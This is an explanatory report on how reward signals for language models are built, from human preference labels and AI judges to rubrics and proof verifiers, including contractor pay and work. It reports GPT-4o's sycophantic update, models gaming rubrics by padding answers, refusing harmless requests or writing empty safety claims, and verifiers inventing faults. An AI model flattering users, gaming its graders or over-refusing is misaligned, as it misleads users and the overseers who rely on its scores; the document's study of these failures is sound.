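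OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) taught the safety rules to the model. The researchers put the relevant rules in the prompt and had a reasoning model write a trace that applied them. A judge model, also given the rules, scored the responses, and the researchers discarded the poor ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it would have to recall the rules from memory. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the same judge scored the model's answers without seeing its traces.

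People still wrote the safety rules, but no one had to write example traces or answers for this. In both methods, a few pages written by people replaced a very large number of human judgments.

### Pairs that need no judge

For Olmo 3 Think, the Allen Institute for AI made preference pairs without any judge, human or machine. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts, each answered by two models, with the answer from Qwen3 32B always labeled as preferred and the one from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. The label is wrong if the small model gives the better answer, but this should be uncommon when the other model is more than 50 times its size.

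The team turned to this method after further SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B made Olmo worse. The same kind of trace became useful again when the team paired it with a much weaker one and used DPO to train Olmo to prefer the stronger one.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the gap between two answers even if the better one is unremarkable. The paper tested this on the 8-billion-parameter *Tülu 3* model after supervised fine-tuning. Training with preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model produced an average score 0.4 points higher than training on the original *Tülu 3* preference data, whose preferred answers came from much stronger models. Answers from a small Llama model raised the GSM8K score by 5.5 points, although that Llama was worse at GSM8K than the model being trained.

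In the larger Olmo 3 Think, with 32 billion parameters, this stage raised AIME 2025 from 66.2% to 70.7%, LiveCodeBench from 75.8% to 81.9% and AlpacaEval from 69.1% to 78.6%, but lowered IFEval from 83.9% to 80.6%. NVIDIA's RLHF, whose reward model was trained partly on human choices, also improved code and chat but worsened instruction-following. At least some of what preference tuning does for a reasoning model therefore doesn't depend on human taste, and "preference" here mostly refers to the format of the data.

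People still supplied many of the prompts. More than 40,000 of the 200,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI judge scored the answers to general chat prompts, which made up about a fifth of the total.

### Human ratings as an answer key for a judge

NVIDIA still uses human preferences, but to train a judge. Its main collection, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 human-annotated samples, up from 9,125 in the previous version. Specialists annotated 54% of the samples in the current version, covering science, programming and languages other than English.

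Human labels may also depend on which company supplies the annotators. Scale AI supplied them for general, science and programming questions, and Translated supplied them for questions in other languages. Translated's annotators called one answer only "slightly better" more often than Scale's did. The researchers suspect that Scale had trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts. A reward model trained on such data may learn a vendor's rating habits along with people's preferences.

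For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 46,000 human-annotated pairs from the two HelpSteer collections and roughly 36,000 generated pairs. In the generated pairs, they reversed the Olmo arrangement by preferring a weaker model's answer to the real question over a stronger model's answer to a slightly off-topic version. This trained the reward model to score a relevant answer above a more polished one that missed the point. The researchers had also tried prompting strong models for subtly wrong answers, but that didn't work.

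They also tested whether far more preference data would help. WorldPM, a model that other researchers had trained on about 15 million preferences, learned faster at first. After longer training, an ordinary Qwen model of the same size slightly overtook it, scoring 95.2% against 94.1% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. With a starting model this capable, tens of thousands of well-chosen preference pairs may be enough.

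*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that reasons before it scores. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, on votes from Chatbot Arena, and on synthetic safety data. The judge reads two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and produces three numbers: a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer, and a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward is

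reward = −(error in first score) − (error in second score) − (error in ranking)

with a further penalty of 10 if it breaks the required format. Suppose the labels in the data are 4, 2 and 2, and the judge outputs 4, 3 and 3. The errors are 0, 1 and 1, so the reward is −2. A perfect match earns 0. NVIDIA used GRPO for this, so the judge practised on human ratings much as a reasoning model practises on mathematics, with the ratings as the answer key.

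The judge then supplied rewards for Nemotron 3 Nano in a preference stage between two rounds of RLVR. Each prompt had 16 answers. NVIDIA arranged them in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same preference datasets and an AI judge trained in the same way, but this judge compared all the pairs. One set of human ratings can therefore be used for several models and for millions of answers that the annotators never saw.

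### How often do AI judges agree with people?

How often a model judge agrees with human experts depends heavily on which answers it has to compare. In an early test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of pairs, excluding ties, which was about as often as the experts agreed with each other (81%).

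Judges do much worse at predicting the votes of ordinary users. *ReflectRM* (2026) compares several judges on two tests:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 93.1% | 62.2% |
| ReflectRM, smaller version | 85.3% | 63.9% |
| ReflectRM, larger version | 87.9% | 64.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on either test. According to *ConsistRM* (2026), RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons from 23 sources, in chat, safety and reasoning, and many of them have a clearly better answer. The paper describes PPE-Preference as pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users voted on, from 20 models and in more than 121 languages. Skywork-Reward has the best score of the three on RewardBench and the worst on PPE-Preference, so a judge that can spot errors isn't necessarily good at predicting what people like. Wang and colleagues also found that the reward model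 with the highest RewardBench score did not always produce the best model after RLHF.

A score of 64% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, because each vote records one person's choice, often between two good answers. Even OpenAI's trained contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Without several votes on the same pair of answers, one can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

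Agreement on creative writing falls in between: in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the strongest judge agreed with 79% of labels derived from readers' votes on stories. The researchers caution that this figure applies to the original stories. It does not measure whether people would agree with the judge about stories by a model trained to score well with it. This second kind of agreement is the one that matters in reinforcement learning, because the model keeps producing answers unlike those used to test the judge.

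Some researchers have also removed human labels from the judge's training. *ConsistRM* rewards a judge for being consistent with itself, which is similar to the majority voting others have used for mathematics. It reports better results than competing methods with no human-annotated training data, though the researchers still needed benchmarks with human preferences to measure this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses people's written critiques, and reports that a learned substitute for part of that supervision performs about as well as full human supervision with far fewer resources.

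### Position, length and a judge's own style

Position bias, where a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, can be large. Zheng and colleagues showed model judges two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and an early version of Claude in 24%. These cases were difficult because the same model had written both answers, and the judges are now old. But NVIDIA evidently still considered the bias worth correcting, since it trained its judge on every pair in both orders and had it judge answers in both positions during RLHF.

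Length bias is harder to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. Wang and colleagues found that small reward models gave more weight to an answer's style than to its overall quality. Models trained with them lost more of their ArenaHard score when the test corrected for style.

In Nemotron 3 Nano, the reasoning trace grew longer, although the judge saw only the final answer. NVIDIA does not consider this reward hacking. Longer reasoning may have led to slightly better answers, but most of the chat prompts didn't need it. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for being shorter than the other answers to the same prompt, and an extra bonus for the shortest answer if its quality score was near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30%, and NVIDIA reports no loss of accuracy.

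The evidence that models favour their own answers is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude gave its own a rate about 25% higher, but the researchers considered the data too limited to establish a bias. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers.

In reinforcement learning, all the answers in a group come from the model being trained, so a judge can't favour one company's model over another's. It could still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. Over many updates, the model would then pick up the judge's style, and a benchmark with a related judge would count this as an improvement.

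### When users' ratings become a reward

While some developers were replacing human judgments with AI ones, OpenAI added judgments from ChatGPT's users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

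When a model praises a user's idea, that same user decides whether to give the answer a thumbs-up. A contractor comparing answers about someone else's business plan has less reason to enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant. The user also sees only one answer, with nothing to compare it to, and only users who feel like clicking provide any data.

The episode shows that more human approval can make a model worse, although it does not show that user ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and each had looked beneficial separately. The usual checks also failed to catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the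 release.

The clearest documented use of users' ratings in 2026 is more indirect. The preference data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes a commercially usable part of a collection of about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes. NVIDIA mixes these votes with ratings from paid annotators to train a judge, so a click never becomes a reward directly. Arena users also judge answers to their own questions, so flattery could still influence them, although they choose between two anonymous answers. In 2026, DeepSeek collected complaints about its newest model instead of scores, and its agents turn those complaints into new tasks.

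### From rating answers to writing tests

Scale AI supplies training data to several large developers. Chetan Rane, its head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments, said in an interview published in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

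This is a company's estimate, from the executive in charge of the growing product. It is unclear whether the share refers to hours, contracts or revenue. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't separate verifiable tasks from preference work. Scale's preference work could also have grown while its share of the total fell, if the total grew enough. Rane's example suggests that what is new is the building of practice sites. To train a model to use banking websites, people build an imitation of one that covers almost every step a customer might take.

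A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), attributes the change to the limits of ratings. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever but remained unreliable, except in programming, where software can test code. Developers therefore began paying professionals in other fields to define good work in enough detail for a model to practise against the definition.

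The article follows a writer, identified as Katya, who took jobs through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. In her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The project stopped two days after she joined. Nobody had told her which company's model she was training.

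Doctors do similar work. Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026) that the emergency physician Alice Chiao writes questions from cases she has seen, both as a patient would ask them and as a doctor would. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade a model's answers. Mercor also hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write jokes and rubrics, but this worked poorly because, according to its chief executive, Brendan Foody, ideas of what is funny differ too much from place to place.

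Some experts also correct reasoning line by line, although DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such corrections. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend's work for Outlier, a Scale subsidiary. He wrote a mathematics problem with a single final answer, and the model tried to reach that answer. If its reasoning went wrong, he marked and replaced the first bad line, and the model continued from there. A correct trace typically took up to three or four corrections. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, but it suggests that at least some customers were still paying for human reasoning.

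Outlier paid the worker nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly, so the time he spent looking for problems hard enough to train on could go unpaid. Such problems get harder to find as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, another data company, designs problems that he believes no model will solve for two years. But he has seen the latest ChatGPT solve one in half an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on pay.

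### Pay, spending and the people who do the work

Most pay figures come from companies that are recruiting. Mercor told CBS News (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*) that its jobs pay an average of $105 an hour. A generalist who checks AI search results earns $50, and one psychiatry listing offers up to $350. Dagens PS gives a newer average of $111 from Mercor's website, and about $125 according to Foody.

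Averages across the industry are much lower. Mercor compiled data from job sites and found that the typical AI trainer earns $31 an hour, with simple tasks paying $12 to $25. Some workers recruited for Swedish-language labelling report earning as little as €3 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job listings, found that rates for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 at the lowest-paying platform to $300 at the highest-paying.

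Advertised rates can also overstate what people earn. Outlier advertised $50 an hour to circe's friend, but about half of his tasks were reviewing other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If he had split his time evenly, he would have averaged $37.50 an hour, and less after counting his unpaid attempts.

Estimates of total spending are rough. Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told CNN that the industry serving AI developers in this way is worth at least $17 billion, a figure that covers far more than preference data. Mercor claimed in February 2026 to be paying its experts over $1 million a day, and later over $4 million. At $111 an hour, $4 million pays for about 36,000 hours of work a day. Mercor says 30,000 professionals work through it each week, so they would average about eight hours a week each.

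The company's revenue figures are harder to compare. CNN reported an annual rate of over $500 million in February. The Swedish report puts gross revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion in June, four months after it passed $1 billion, so also around February. The two reports may define revenue differently.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Mercor hired more than 30,000 in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Foody told CNN that software engineers are the most sought after, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some are training models to do the kind of work they lost. Katya had worked in content marketing before AI automated much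 of it.

A dataset sold as human-labelled may contain some AI labels, because people paid to criticise a model's answers sometimes use AI to do it. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing it.

### Is human preference data declining?

None of the developers, vendors or analysts cited here publishes a count of human preference labels over time. The claim that developers use fewer of them is an inference from published recipes such as these:

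| Model or method | Year | Human-labelled preference data | Comparisons labelled another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | None |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 135,296 comparisons | 182,831, by a model applying principles |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | None reported for helpfulness | 66,000, by DeepSeek-V3 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | None | 200,000, by the size of the model that answered |
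| Nemotron-Cascade | 2025 | About 46,000 comparisons | About 36,000, by how the researchers made the pair |

The table supports the conclusion that a competitive reasoning model no longer needs new human preferences, but it can't establish whether the total number of preferences collected is rising or falling. HelpSteer more than quadrupled in size between its second and third versions, and the Arena collection adds many more votes. Free datasets also reduce how much each new developer has to collect, so human judgments can become more widely used even if people make fewer of them.

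These recipes come mostly from developers who publish their methods, and may not reflect what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Contractors' accounts suggest that some customers still buy ratings. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another, in which she judged how well chatbots followed instructions and whether their tone was right in conversations with real users. One contractor in Mint's report spent part of her time rating AI-generated videos.

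## How are answers rewarded when no program can check them?

The contractors who write ideal answers and grading criteria mostly work on tasks that a verifier can't handle, such as medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. A program that looked for "150" would reward a lucky guess and fail a sound answer that gave a range or called for another blood test first.

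Writing is harder still to check because there is no answer key, and two good stories may have nothing in common. A proof is either right or wrong, but a simple program can't judge its steps if they are written in ordinary prose.

### From a checklist to a number

A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria and gives each a weight. A person or a model writes the criteria, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Suppose a medical rubric awards 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other medicines, and −4 for naming a dose without knowing the patient's weight. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 5 − 4 = 1 point. The reward is that score divided by the maximum, 5 + 3 = 8, which gives 1/8 = 0.125.

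The choice of divisor matters. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

If the rubric included a weight of −4, this formula would score the same answer 1/4 and a perfect answer 8/4, or 2. The researchers prevent this by wording each fault as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving it a positive weight. They weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and those about avoiding a fault at 0.9.

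The bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one fault to avoid, with weights that total 5.3. An answer that applied the formula correctly and used the patient's data, but recommended the full 780, would still score at least 1.7, about a third of the total. This may do no harm under GRPO if most of the other answers in the group recommend 150, because the dangerous answer then becomes less likely despite its partial credit. But if every answer in the group recommends 780, GRPO reinforces the best-explained one.

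Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up weights, though it is harder to see why an answer got its score.

### What rubrics add to a plain AI judge

HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, gives an idea of how much work doctors can put into rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues report 48,000 clinician-written criteria, or nearly ten per conversation and about 180 per physician.

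Although HealthBench is a test, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used part of it for training. They set aside 1,000 conversations and trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the rest. In the reinforcement learning runs, GPT-4o mini judged 16 answers to each question.

| Training method | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Plain AI judge, rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
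| AI judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubrics beat the plain judge by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric gained 7.8 points. Model-written rubrics with no reference beat the judge with a reference by only 0.3 points, which hardly supports the paper's claim that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpasses that judge. *VerifyBench* (2025) also found that judges depend on references. Removing the reference lowered accuracy by about 5 to 18%, and one Llama 4 model fell from 90.0% to 74.0%.

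In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, is a useful check because its questions are multiple choice. Training with rubrics beat the plain judge by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The gain seems real, but much smaller when the test doesn't resemble the training.

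A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels used to weight the criteria raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about faults left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the fault criteria didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes other models will make. Careless wording may also have contributed. The published bicarbonate rubric describes a fault as "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that took this literally and gave it a positive weight would reward an answer for leaving the warning out.

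### Rubrics written by models

The result was 35.9% with model-written rubrics and 34.8% with human-written ones. The model-written rubrics were based on reference answers, so they still relied on expertise supplied earlier, even if doctors no longer need to write the rubrics themselves.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested judges without that help. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that already had human preferences. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, without seeing the answers. A judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the experts' rubric.

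| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges scored lower because the researchers favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap between the last two columns is probably smaller on ordinary requests. But it was about as wide for GPT-5.1 as for the much older GPT-4o mini, so better models had not closed it by early 2026. Extra computing didn't close it either: GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

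One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this and define what it could handle. The model-written rubric required a particular library that the user hadn't mentioned, and it led the judge to prefer code that was falsely presented as complete. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written one rewarded correct arithmetic on an invented 3%.

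Other comparisons find similar omissions. In *RubricRAG* (2026), generated medical rubrics captured the general aim of human ones but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing the generator similar human examples, or training it on human rubrics, brought its rubrics closer to the human ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) used expert guidance to generate rubrics for financial research. These rubrics matched 41 to 81% of experts' criteria on three benchmarks, compared with 33 to 46% for rubrics from a model asked directly.

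Generated rubrics can also be too easy. On the pancreatic cancer questions in *PanCanBench* (2026), models scored an average of 17.9 points higher with generated rubrics than with human-curated ones, and the best model averaged 95.2%. Only 4 of the 22 models moved by more than one place in the ranking, so generated rubrics may be good enough for comparing models. They could be worse for training, because GRPO learns little when nearly every answer gets full marks.

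Human-written rubrics don't always work best. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that its automated rubrics for research questions did significantly better than both human-written rubrics and rubrics a model wrote from its own knowledge. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a trained rubric generator produced better research agents than GPT-5's rubrics or a general human-written set. The general set is a weak baseline, since Gunjal and colleagues had already found that using one list for every question works poorly. The generator had also learned from human preferences, so its standard still came from people.

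### When a model outgrows its rubric

A person typically writes a rubric once per question or type of task, and the model trains against it many times. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how a model can learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose. It may pad an answer to seem complete, refuse harmless requests to score well on safety, or simply write "I have ensured safety".

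Some systems rewrite the rubric as the model changes. Shan and Shao give an example from one of these, EvoLM, in which the vague criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The new criterion is much harder to satisfy with empty phrases, but it is practically an answer key, and if 144 is wrong, it rewards a wrong answer.

The survey proposes an alarm for criteria whose meaning changes during training. A developer would regularly have the judge score the same fixed set of answers and calculate

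drift = 1 − correlation between the current scores and the original scores

If the judge's scores on a fixed set of answers drifted far enough, that would trigger new rubrics or a human audit. Shan and Shao have not tested this, and it would catch only changes in how the judge scores. A judge that doesn't change will give the fixed answers the same scores every time, so the drift will be 0 even if the model being trained has learned to fool it. A person has to look at new answers to catch that.

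It is hard to tell how often developers use rubric-like criteria in training. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports suggest this practice, but note that these reports often describe it only in part.

### Training a grader on experts' scores

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training but returned to them in late 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs as a mathematician would, then used its grades as rewards. They call this model a verifier, but it is a learned judge, not a program of the kind RLVR uses. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs by program, but only if the proofs are written in a formal language.

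The team collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mainly from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

The verifier read a problem and a proof, described any faults, and gave a score. If it used the required format, its reward was

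reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

DeepSeek rewarded its verifier, a model that scores proofs, for matching an expert's scores. If the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier's reward was 0.5. But a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 received full reward even if the fault it described didn't exist. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its criticism, so the verifier could receive nothing for a correct score if it had invented the fault.

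The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the training signal, so part of that rise may reflect the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs and assess them:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment

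A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model claims it is perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults. A rigorous proof with a sound assessment earns 1, so the model has a reason to admit mistakes and a much stronger one to fix them.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. DeepSeek first had the verifier point out possible faults for mathematicians to review, then automated the labelling:

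1. The verifier analyses a proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times, and the majority decides whether the criticism holds.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no criticism holds up, it gets 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

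Repeated checking works for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a gap in 10% of its analyses, the chance that at least one of 64 analyses finds it is 1 − 0.9^64, or about 99.9%. But more analyses won't help if the verifier never detects that kind of gap, and the flawed proof gets a score of 1. Majority voting on mathematics answers has the same weakness.

The later labels still depend on the first human scores, because the verifier and the meta-verifier learned from them what counts as a fault. People also made decisions in the grading rules, such as refusing to accept a citation in place of a proof. If the mathematicians tended to miss a certain kind of error, both models may have learned to miss it too, and the automatic labels would then pass that tendency on to the next round.

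DeepSeek trains the proof writer and the verifier in turn, so that the verifier can still judge the proofs as they get harder. The proof writer starts each round from the verifier's parameters, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills and trains on the new, harder proofs. Human experts also graded the final results. They found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest whose best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each, and up to 16 rounds of refinement. They are still good evidence that the verifier's standards stayed fairly close to the mathematicians', at least on contest problems.

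### A model that judges its own answers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI had its K2 model judge its own answers to requests such as creative writing. K2 wrote several answers and compared them in pairs, using three sets of rubrics. The first expressed the company's general values, the second aimed to prevent reward hacking, and staff wrote the third for particular kinds of request. K2 could weigh the rubrics against its own judgment, except for any criteria Moonshot made mandatory.

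People contributed the rubrics and the preference data that first taught K2 to judge, but they didn't have to score the new answers K2 wrote during training.

Moonshot also kept the judge up to date by training it on K2's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. For instance, if one program passes its tests and another fails, the judge can learn to prefer the one that passes without a person labeling the pair. Moonshot argues that this grounds the judge's more subjective decisions in objective results, and it credits the whole process with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want.

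Learning to spot faulty programs may well make a judge more careful in general, but it's much less clear that it helps the judge recognize a good poem. Because the same parameters write the text and judge it, training could reinforce a preference for some cliché, and no coding test would reveal this. To measure how much learning from code improves the judging of writing, researchers could train one copy of K2 with the updated judge and another with a frozen one, then ask people to compare the two copies' writing.

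### Rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

If a question has a good reference answer but too many acceptable wordings for a simple match, a developer can do without a judge. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The developer removes that answer, puts the reference answer in its place, and measures how probable the model considers it. If the reasoning makes the reference answer more likely, it earns a higher reward. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of this probability:

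reward = log P(reference answer | question, model's reasoning)

VeriFree, a method from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), rewards a piece of reasoning with the probability that the model will then write exactly the reference answer. If that probability is 25%, VeriFree gives a reward of 0.25 every time, while ordinary RLVR with an exact-match verifier would give 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is the same. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, this holds when there is a single correct answer. Like exact matching, VeriFree therefore fails to reward good answers worded differently from the reference, and adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

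*RLPR* (2025) reduces this sensitivity by averaging the probabilities of the individual tokens. Suppose a three-token reference answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, because the model gave most of the probability for the last word to a synonym. Multiplying them and taking the cube root, which adjusts for length, gives 0.20. The plain average is 0.60, so one unexpected word lowers the score much less.

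*Checking the Checkers* reports that on general questions, this average scored about 0.90 at separating good answers from bad ones, as labeled by humans, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a model trained as a verifier 0.69. The review adds that such rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that the same method gets different results in papers that use different graders.

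The human contribution can be as small as one reference answer per question, which a developer can reuse throughout training. The reward comes from the probability the model itself assigns to that answer, so there is no separate judge for the model to surpass. These probabilities change with every update, but the reference answer stays the same. Even once the model can write something better, the reward still favours reasoning that leads to the reference answer. This hardly matters for a chemical formula, which can't be improved, but it could matter a lot for an essay.

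### Verification, or preference by another name?

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a broader form of RLVR. Their formula reduces to RLVR when a rubric has one criterion, "the answer matches the key", with a weight of 1. But it also fits a rubric whose only criterion is "a typical user would like this answer", which is a preference. The formula doesn't require a program to apply the criterion, which is what made RLVR different and kept an answer's style from affecting its reward. When an AI judge applies the criterion, developers have to worry about the judge's biases again.

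*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, treats rubrics as a complement to verifiable rewards. It describes one project in which combining the two worked better than using either alone, and another in which rubrics penalised unsound steps that an answer key would have let through. In those cases, rubrics extend verification by catching mistakes that the program misses.

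Kimi K2's method is much closer to preference modelling. Its judge starts from preference data and compares answers in pairs, so the main novelty is the written criteria that guide the comparison. The generator that learns rubrics from human preferences is similar, since its criteria are partly a written prediction of what people would choose. DeepSeek's proof grader is also a learned reward model, but the mathematicians who trained it judged whether proofs were valid. A counterexample can show that such a judgment is wrong, whereas nothing comparable can show that a reader was wrong to prefer one story to another.

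*Checking the Checkers* distinguishes between misapplying a good criterion and correctly applying a bad one. A better judge fixes only the first kind of error. Bad criteria seem to be the larger problem in *RubricBench*, where replacing DeepSeek-V3.2's own rubrics with human ones raised its accuracy by 27 points. It still got about 15% of pairs wrong with the human rubrics, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to misapplied criteria and partly to real ambiguity. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

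Whether rubric training counts as verification depends mostly on the criteria. Two doctors should agree on whether an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents, but they may disagree on how many points to deduct for a missing warning, and "helpful" is an even vaguer criterion. Shan and Shao cite only moderate agreement between rubric-based judgments of such qualities and human consensus, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Preferences also determine which criteria go into the rubric and how much weight each gets, even if a program could check every one.

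## How do automatic checks fail, and who finds the failures?

A verifier, the program that checks answers, can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). A false negative wastes a good attempt, but a false positive is usually worse because training then makes the wrong answer more likely, and the model may learn to produce many more like it.

### Right answers that a program rejects

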